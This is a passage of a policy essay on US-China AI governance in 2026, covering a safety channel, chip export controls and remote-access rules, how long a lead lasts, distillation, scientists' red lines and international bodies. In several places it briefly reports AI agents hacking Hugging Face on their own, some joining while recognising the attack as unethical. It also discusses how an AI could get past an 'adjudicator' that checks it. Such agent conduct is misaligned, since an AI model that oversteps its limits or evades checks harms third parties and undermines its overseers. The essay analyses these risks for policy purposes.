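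Each side also suspects that the other's concern about safety is a trick. ChinaTechNews.com reports that in September Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. The tone has softened since, but the suspicion remains. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent said the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

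The arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research says Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since the midterm elections. The Geneva talks did not continue after the last change of president. An unwritten military promise would be even easier for a successor to ignore, since no text would show what Trump had agreed to.

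Linking the AI talks to trade has advantages. Bessent and He meet often, both have direct access to their presidents, and the trade talks give them a reason to keep meeting even when they make little progress on AI. The Geneva talks had no such support. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China protested. The meeting went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging.

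China has cut off safety talks during past disputes. It canceled military talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and it suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If reports of AI incidents go through the same political offices, a channel could fail when it is most needed. Letting technical staff exchange reports without a minister's permission might keep it open. Military crisis communications could provide a second route. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on them, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

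### Whether a small step helps or delays

Supporters of modest agreements can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents, and the next year they signed their first agreement limiting strategic weapons. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, so they might well have signed these treaties without a hotline, but the hotline did not prevent stronger agreements, and it proved useful in 1967. It did nothing to slow the arms race, however, and the two countries' combined nuclear stockpiles roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986.

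The 2015 cybercrime agreement between the United States and China is a less encouraging precedent. Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack companies to steal their secrets for commercial gain, and they set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. The security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions the following year, though the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Although they could use the hotline to complain, it gave them no way to enforce the promise.

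It is hard to name a stronger agreement that the US-China channel has displaced, because Trump opposed binding rules before he agreed to it, and McGuire is probably right that China would not accept much more at present. The worry that the channel will replace stronger action is still reasonable, since a president who dislikes regulation can present any dialogue as proof that he has dealt with the problem. At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei asked governments to begin with narrow promises, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify compliance and build a global alert system. The channel could become part of such a system.

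The channel may strengthen the case for domestic rules, because American officials cannot warn China about an accident that a company has not noticed or disclosed. They would also have little right to complain about Chinese silence if their own developers were free to say nothing. Congress could require frontier developers to monitor their agents and report break-ins within days, without waiting for China to agree.

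## Chip export controls and the American lead

While American and Chinese officials discuss AI's dangers, the United States is trying to keep its best AI chips away from Chinese companies. Supporters of these export controls argue that they protect the American lead in AI, and that American developers can be careful only while they are ahead. Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. Other critics expect them to speed up China's own chip industry, or would rather trade them for something in return. A longer lead leaves more time for caution, and recent estimates put the current lead at several months.

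### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. Exporters need a license, which BIS refuses by default for most advanced chips. BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

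Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding since 2022 "albeit in fits and starts". In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different limits on chip imports. In May, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it took another year and a half to replace it. In the meantime, it relaxed one important control on sales to China.

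### The H200 exception

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US Treasury taking 25% of each sale. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put the decision into effect on January 15. BIS now considers each application on its merits for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them.

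The exporter must show that the sale won't delay any American customer's order, and its shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments within the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. The buyer must also keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. A Chinese company can apply on these terms only for chips it will use in China. If it wants H200s for its data center in Malaysia, BIS still applies a presumption of denial.

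Few of these chips reached mainland China in the following months. American officials had approved about ten buyers by May, and three of them (ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent) could together buy more than 400,000 H200s. But on July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

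The main obstacle was China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which has to approve every purchase and for months approved none. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each over the summer, together at most 5% of what Washington had approved for the three companies. Chinese regulators want buyers to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that one company's full allowance of 100,000 chips would need 125 megawatts, more than a fifth of the capacity of all Hong Kong's data centers.

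Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China increased in the fall, then stopped. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in these sales for the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The figure covers all Hopper-generation chips, including the H200. If all the chips sold were H200s and cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000. On November 17 the company said it was no longer shipping these products to China, but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

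The number of chips matters because training a frontier model takes so many. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 10,000 H200s would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the American state laws begin to apply. A company with 100,000 H200s could do it in about a month.

### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips could still rent them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But the rule didn't expressly cover a foreign data center that bought the chips itself and sold Chinese customers time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion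 from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centers over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024.

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19 and also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the BIS website.

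Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. A company with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so access below the threshold is enough for ordinary business but not for training a frontier model.

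Suppose a Malaysian data center owns 20,000 H100s and rents 5,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer through a broker in Singapore. The rented chips have a combined TPP of 79 million, more than six times the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a center has 90 days from the rule's effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license to keep the customer. Anyone selling it more chips has to ask who its customers are and who owns them. If the center can't or won't answer, the seller has to resolve the matter before shipping. A center that buys its chips before it has any Chinese customers still needs permission to take on a large one later.

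The Chinese developer could try to rent 700 chips from each of fifty data centers. The rule counts centers together if they are networked to share work, and training one large model across them would usually require such a network. The developer could more easily use separate centers to answer customers' questions with a model it had already trained. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app.

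The rule adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

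### Whether the new rule will hold

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. BIS had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought regulating such services required a new law. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. A data center that relied on the earlier advice would have a reasonable argument in court.

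BIS's commitment to the rule is also unclear. Its announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the attribution as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule, yet BIS has to review the license applications and investigate violations.

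Enforcement was already difficult when officials only had to track physical chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that some of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell Ultra chips recently turned up in a data center used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. Officials now also have to find out who is using chips that haven't moved. They will depend on the data centers' records and on foreign governments, some of which profit from the business. Malaysia may help, since its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

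### A lead to spend on safety

In his June essay, Amodei argues for controls by imagining powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data center. A government could put 10 million of them to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on intelligence. A government with fewer chips could run fewer geniuses. Amodei also fears that an authoritarian government could use powerful AI to make its rule permanent.

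In response, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to adversaries and defend one another against attacks that used AI. Members would adopt compatible safety rules, so that companies wouldn't face conflicting requirements in each country. They would also realize AI's benefits faster, for example by coordinating the approval of new drugs. To join, a government would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

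The essay says little about using the lead to slow down. Amodei had connected the two in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he described the time gained by denying chips to autocracies as a buffer that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. This directly addresses the prisoner's dilemma between countries, because a developer with a two-year lead can test for three more months and still be ahead.

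Amodei says the controls have been a major contributor to the American lead, and there is some evidence that Chinese developers are short of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei and went back to Nvidia's. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that he had asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and been allotted 16,000. But the effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of other American advantages, such as much greater investment.

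A lead over China gives American AI companies room to be cautious, but it doesn't ensure that they will be. OpenAI would still be competing with Google even if every Chinese laboratory closed. To use the lead to improve safety, the United States would need its own rules or an agreement among its companies, such as the limits on the pace of progress that Amodei proposed in September.

### The charge of containment

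Chinese officials don't accept that the controls serve safety. VOA reports that after the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade with other countries. State-backed media had already dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering.

American sources give the charge considerable support. In the January rule, BIS cited the need to maintain the United States' "technological superiority" and said the conditions should prevent China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Amodei writes that the coalition would leave democracies best placed to "contain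 and outcompete" repressive governments.

The controls also do not depend on how safely a company behaves. A Chinese developer that gave outside evaluators the access METR has at Anthropic would need the same licenses as one that did no testing. If American officials mainly wanted to prevent accidents, they could offer careful developers better terms.

Supporters of the controls reply that accidents aren't the only danger. The same chips can help an army plan attacks, and a foreign government can't easily tell whether a company is sharing them with the military, however careful the company's safety team is. The controls are also narrower than a plan to hold back China's whole economy would be, since they permit recommender systems and modest amounts of rented computing. Containment is still a fair description of much of what American officials say they want, and the two sides disagree over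 whether it is justified. This complicates the safety talks, because a Chinese official who hears an American propose slower development has good reason to ask whether it would slow China more than the United States.

### Chinese self-sufficiency

Even people who want the United States to stay ahead disagree about whether controls help. Chipmakers improve by selling chips, fixing what customers complain about and investing the profits in the next design. The controls kept Nvidia out of China, so Huawei gained customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, told investors that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. If Chinese chips become good enough, the United States will lose the sales and its power to restrict the supply. Kessler made a related argument for the H200 exception, saying that controlled sales would strengthen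 "the American technology ecosystem".

Beijing's response to that exception supports part of this argument. It kept out most of the hundreds of thousands of chips on offer, even though Chinese companies wanted them, and left the mainland market largely to Chinese manufacturers. It had already barred state-funded data centers from using foreign AI chips. After four years of controls, Chinese officials have reason to expect any American supply could stop again.

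Selling China more chips would probably not keep it dependent on American suppliers. The Chinese government began building its own chip industry years before the controls, and it now limits chip imports even when the US allows them. The controls have probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway.

Export controls may also give the United States useful time even if China eventually builds its own chip industry. According to the DeepSeek transcript, Huawei could make about 750,000 AI chips this year for all of China's AI companies, and Liang expected the shortage to last around three years. If the most dangerous systems arrive within two years, as Amodei thinks they may, a three-year shortage could be very valuable. If they take ten years, the controls might leave the United States facing a rival that makes its own chips and has much less interest in what Washington wants.

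### Controls as something to trade

The Trump administration has already traded one export control. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea a month later, BIS suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) notes that China suspended its new export limits on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, after the same talks. In a review of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the government was increasingly using export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly for national security.

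China might accept limits on AI development in return for chips, and advocates of a safety agreement could ask for that bargain. The United States could release the chips in stages as China kept its promises, and inspectors might use records of where the chips went to help check compliance.

The H200 would be a poor offer, since Beijing has turned most of them away. Chinese companies want Blackwell chips badly enough to rent them abroad or get them illegally, so access to those would be worth much more. It would also be riskier, because the United States can't take a chip back if China breaks the agreement. Amodei opposes relaxing controls in exchange for cooperation on safety. Trading controls for minerals or tariffs also makes it harder to persuade allies that the controls are essential to security.

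The controls may reduce the goodwill needed for a safety agreement. Guo said that the November rule violated understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary measures" in response. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen that week.

### How long the lead is

Researchers usually measure the lead by how long ago the best American model reached the level of today's best Chinese one. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

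Neither figure fully measures the American lead. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, and although many of the best open models are Chinese, some are American, and some Chinese models are closed. The British figure covers two models and one kind of ability. An older Epoch comparison of the two countries, from January 2026, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps of 4 to 14 months. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months.

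All these comparisons depend on what companies release and what tests measure. An American company may withhold its best model for months, which would make the true lead longer than it looks. A developer can also train a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, which would make a follower look closer than it is. Even if two countries had equally good models, one would be ahead if it had enough chips to run ten times as many copies.

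### How much time a lead can buy

A simple calculation shows how much caution a lead can pay for. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal speed, while the follower continues at its own speed, which is the same as the leader's normal speed. Progress can be counted in months of work at that speed, starting from the follower's present position. After *t* months the follower has reached *t*, and the leader has reached *L* + *st*. They are level when these are equal, which happens when

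*t* = *L* / (1 − *s*).

At its normal speed, the leader would have made *t* months of progress by then. It has made only *st*, so it has gained (1 − *s*)*t* months of extra time, which equals *L*. The table shows the results for a lead of seven months.

| Leader's speed | Months until the follower draws level | Months of progress the leader makes | Months of extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop (*s* = 0) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
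| Half speed (*s* = 0.5) | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Four-fifths speed (*s* = 0.8) | 35 | 28 | 7 |

Slowing down more gradually spreads the extra time over a longer period but doesn't add to it. Seven months is well short of the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and a four-month lead would gain only four months. A twelve-month lead, the top of his range, would gain a year, but only if the United States gave up the whole lead. If it wanted to stay three months ahead, it would gain nine months.

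Tighter controls could improve these figures by slowing China's developers. If they dropped to three-quarters of their present speed while the Americans went at half speed, a seven-month lead would last 28 months and provide 14 extra months, enough to reach Amodei's target. But China's present speed already reflects the existing controls, so a gain of this size would require new restrictions, such as the November rule, to work. If the controls instead helped Chinese chipmakers catch up, China's developers might later speed up and shorten the time available.

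### When the follower learns from the leader

The calculation assumes that slowing the leader would not affect the follower, which is probably wrong. Followers learn from the leader's published research, from employees who change jobs and from seeing that something is possible. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

To distill a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek demonstrated the method on its own models. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with its reasoning model, R1. One of them solved about 73% of the problems on a difficult American high school mathematics exam, compared with about 80% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead, it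 solved 47%.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the accusation. If the accusation is true, at least one Chinese developer adjusts very quickly to a leading American developer's releases.

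Distillation weakens export controls, because copying an ability takes much less computing than discovering it. It also helps explain why the American lead is so short despite the controls. But it also means that the leader would lose less of its lead by slowing down, since the follower would have less to copy.

The calculation can include the follower's dependence on the leader. Let *d* be the share of the follower's speed that depends on the leader's. If the leader slows to a fraction *s* of its original speed, the follower slows to 1 − *d*(1 − *s*) of its own, and the extra time gained before they are level is *L* / (1 − *d*), where *L* is the original lead. With a seven-month lead and *d* = 0.5, the leader gains 14 months instead of the seven it would gain if *d* were 0. If *d* were 1, the follower would slow as much as the leader and never catch up.

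Nobody has measured *d*, and it probably differs between abilities. A Chinese company may need Claude's answers to improve its coding model but not to design a better way of using Huawei's chips. The value of *d* would probably fall during a long slowdown, because the company's engineers would have more reason to do original research once there was less to copy.

The leader can influence *d* through what it releases. A company that delays training but keeps selling its newest model gives followers time to copy it. Keeping a new model internal gives followers less to learn from, but the company loses revenue and fewer outsiders can study the model. Blocking fraudulent accounts would make copying harder without either drawback. If American developers slowed down for several months, researchers could get a first estimate of *d* by watching whether Chinese progress slowed too.

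## Scientists' dialogues and international bodies

Scientists from the United States and China meet to discuss AI's dangers even though their countries compete over chips, and both governments take part in wider international talks on the subject. This cooperation doesn't require a treaty between the two countries. Scientists can name limits before officials are ready to negotiate them, and large groups of countries can agree on evidence or standards. However, no developer in either country has to act on the results.

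### The scientists' red lines

In October 2023, the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with their Chinese counterparts Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Diplomats call such meetings "track two" because the participants can speak frankly but can't commit their governments. At the first meeting, Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, said that developers who can't show their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

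The group met in Beijing in March 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton was among those who signed its best-known document, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories wrote that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
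- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm; or
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The last line protects the other four, because regulators can't rely on tests of a system that knows how to deceive them.

The lines are less precise than they look. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on their own but did little damage. Whether they crossed the fourth line depends on whether it applies to what they did or to what they were able to do. The first line would let a company hand nearly all its research to AI, as long as people helped a little and approved each new model.

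To enforce the lines, the signatories asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Countries would admit foreign AI to their markets only if its home country's rules met a global standard. A jurisdiction with a large market could start restricting access this way without waiting for the United States and China to agree, although the restriction would have little effect on open-weight models.

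The group has met three more times. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed an international body that could eventually set standards for checking whether countries enforce the rules (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for safety tests before deployment, including third-party tests. In London in April 2026, they warned that criminal and terrorist groups with very little technical skill would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

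### What followed from the dialogues

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* interprets the presence of Chinese officials as tacit support, but neither account mentions a promise from the officials.

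Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, but China didn't sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a similar promise about their own models, and 17 Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments that December.

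These promises resemble what the scientists asked for, but there is little evidence that the dialogues caused them. Several Western developers had already published safety policies with thresholds. The EU AI Act's requirement that developers report very large models also resembles the proposed register, but negotiators had settled the Act's main terms three months before the Beijing meeting. No frontier developer is known to spend a third of its research budget on safety.

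Scientists' meetings can still influence policy, though slowly. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defenses against nuclear missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument when American leaders made it in 1967, but five years later his government signed a treaty limiting such defenses. Historians give the scientists some of the credit, though cost and the limits of the technology also mattered. IDAIS may have a similar effect, but possibly too slowly, since Amodei expects the most dangerous AI systems within a few years.

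### Friedman and Mundie's "adjudicator"

Commentators have proposed going further than red lines. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman compared US-China cooperation on AI to Soviet-American nuclear arms control. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025) quotes his warning that unless advanced AI systems have "common trust standards" built in, the two countries "will not be able to do anything together".

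That September, Friedman argued in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* that AI would force the two countries to compete fiercely and cooperate more deeply than ever. He developed the idea with Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. According to a summary on the website Coconote, every device that uses AI would contain an "AI adjudicator" to check the AI's decisions against each country's laws and shared ethical norms.

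Suppose a Chinese company sells an insulin pump to an American hospital, and the pump's AI decides to double a patient's dose. The adjudicator would check whether American medical rules allow the change and whether it violates a norm that both countries accept. If the change failed either check, the pump would keep the old dose and alert a nurse.

The proposal addresses a real problem. Friedman expects trade to shrink if neither country trusts the other's devices, because each will try to become self-sufficient. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department had already banned Chinese software from internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year, because it feared spying and sabotage.

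The adjudicator is much harder to build for a general-purpose model. A simple rule can cap a dose of insulin, but deciding whether a piece of code is part of a cyberattack may take as much skill as writing it. If the adjudicator is less capable than the AI, the AI may get past it. If it is equally capable, people need some reason to trust it more than the AI it checks.

Its supporters point to early experiments in which researchers used fables to improve an AI's moral reasoning. But an AI that can tell right from wrong may still behave badly. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway.

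The two governments would also have to trust the adjudicator, and whoever helped write it could hide a backdoor in it. They disagree about what it should forbid, since an adjudicator that enforced Chinese law would have to censor criticism of the Communist Party. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer could leave the adjudicator out.

A system like the adjudicator could work in pumps, cars and other products with measurable safety limits, if regulators in both countries could inspect the design. It would do little about models that companies are still testing, and such models caused the summer's worst incidents. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, Friedman argues more narrowly for cooperation against AI-powered cyberattacks. The two governments wouldn't need to agree on ethics to do this, because neither wants criminals to be able to shut down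 its hospitals.

### What China proposes abroad

Chinese officials have been asking for international AI rules for years, although American opponents of a slowdown sometimes claim that China has no interest in AI safety. In October 2023 China's foreign ministry supported talks at the United Nations on a new institution to govern AI. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an international public good that brings unprecedented risks. Mayer Brown's *Artificial intelligence a brave new world* (2025) notes that the plan calls for regular risk assessments, risk testing systems and stricter treatment of more dangerous AI. The plan also promotes the free flow of data and wider access to AI. The newsletter issue *World AI Conference Recap* found the plan's safety proposals detailed but its implementation unclear.

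At the same conference in July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. A year later, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). By then the organization had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement. Chinese officials said the organization would focus on practical partnerships and helping developing countries build AI capacity (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

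Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims, but the United States isn't a member, and most members have no frontier developer to regulate. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees the organization in terms of who will set the world's norms for AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to promote Chinese technology in poorer countries. WAICO could still spread useful safety practices among its members, but it can't bring the two leading AI powers together while the United States stays out.

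The day after the signing, Xi Jinping told the conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that campaigns to halt the race to superhuman AI, chose its examples to show that China would cooperate. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, agrees that the speech was new, since it was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular.

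Arcesati is less sure what he meant, because Chinese officials use "controllability" for several things, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks the change came because Chinese models are no longer far behind, so officials can no longer treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote. She adds that China has a commercial reason to show foreign customers that it shares their concerns.

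### What China requires at home

China's binding AI rules are extensive, but they deal mainly with content and particular uses of AI.

| Document | Main subject | Treatment of catastrophic risk | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Banned content, training data, users' rights | No specific rules | Yes |
| Security requirements for generative AI, 2024 | Tests of a model's answers and training data | Mentions self-replication and weapons but sets no test | Guidance that regulators use |
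| Labeling rules, 2025 | Marks on AI-generated text, images and sound | None | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Many kinds of risk | Covers loss of control and weapons | No |

Under the 2023 measures, a company usually has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under the 2024 guidance, developers must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

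A model could pass all of this and still be able to explain how to make a virus more contagious. The guidance advises developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it treats these as long-term concerns. The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover a model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

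Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* suggests one reason for these priorities. It argues that China treats AI mainly as a tool for economic growth and that its leading developers think less about human-level AI than American ones do. Exceptions include DeepSeek, whose founder has made human-level AI the company's goal.

China's leaders are interested in AI safety, but they have turned very little of their interest in catastrophic risk into law. In July 2026, Lu described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest. The US government is open to the same criticism. China already makes companies wait for approval before a public launch, so it could add biology or hacking tests without creating a new system. Schaefer expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish.

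### Summits, institutes and a shared report

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China signed a declaration that AI's risks are international and call for cooperation. Governments have found it harder to agree since then. China didn't sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. It signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused to. The agenda has also widened, as the later summits' names suggest. Paris hosted an "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026.

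A summit can bring ministers and chief executives together and set a deadline. Under the Seoul commitments, companies had to publish safety frameworks before the Paris meeting, and several did. But the governments announced no common risk thresholds in Paris, and nobody can penalize a country or company that breaks a summit promise.

National AI institutes do more technical work. Britain and the United States founded the first two after Bletchley, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed an international network. Its members ran a pilot test using software from Britain and Singapore, and the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Shared methods let one country use another's results. But most of the institutes depend on companies for access to their models and can't block a release. China also isn't in the network.

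China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment for the country's policy on frontier AI, but warn that it faces substantial obstacles at home. Yao is one of its leaders. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, the association hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-linked think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons. The association's experts could probably talk to the network's testers without a new treaty.

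Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the research for governments. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim version in May 2024. The second full edition, backed by more than 30 countries, appeared on February 3, 2026. According to Fattahi's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this edition found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools could be misused and that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions.

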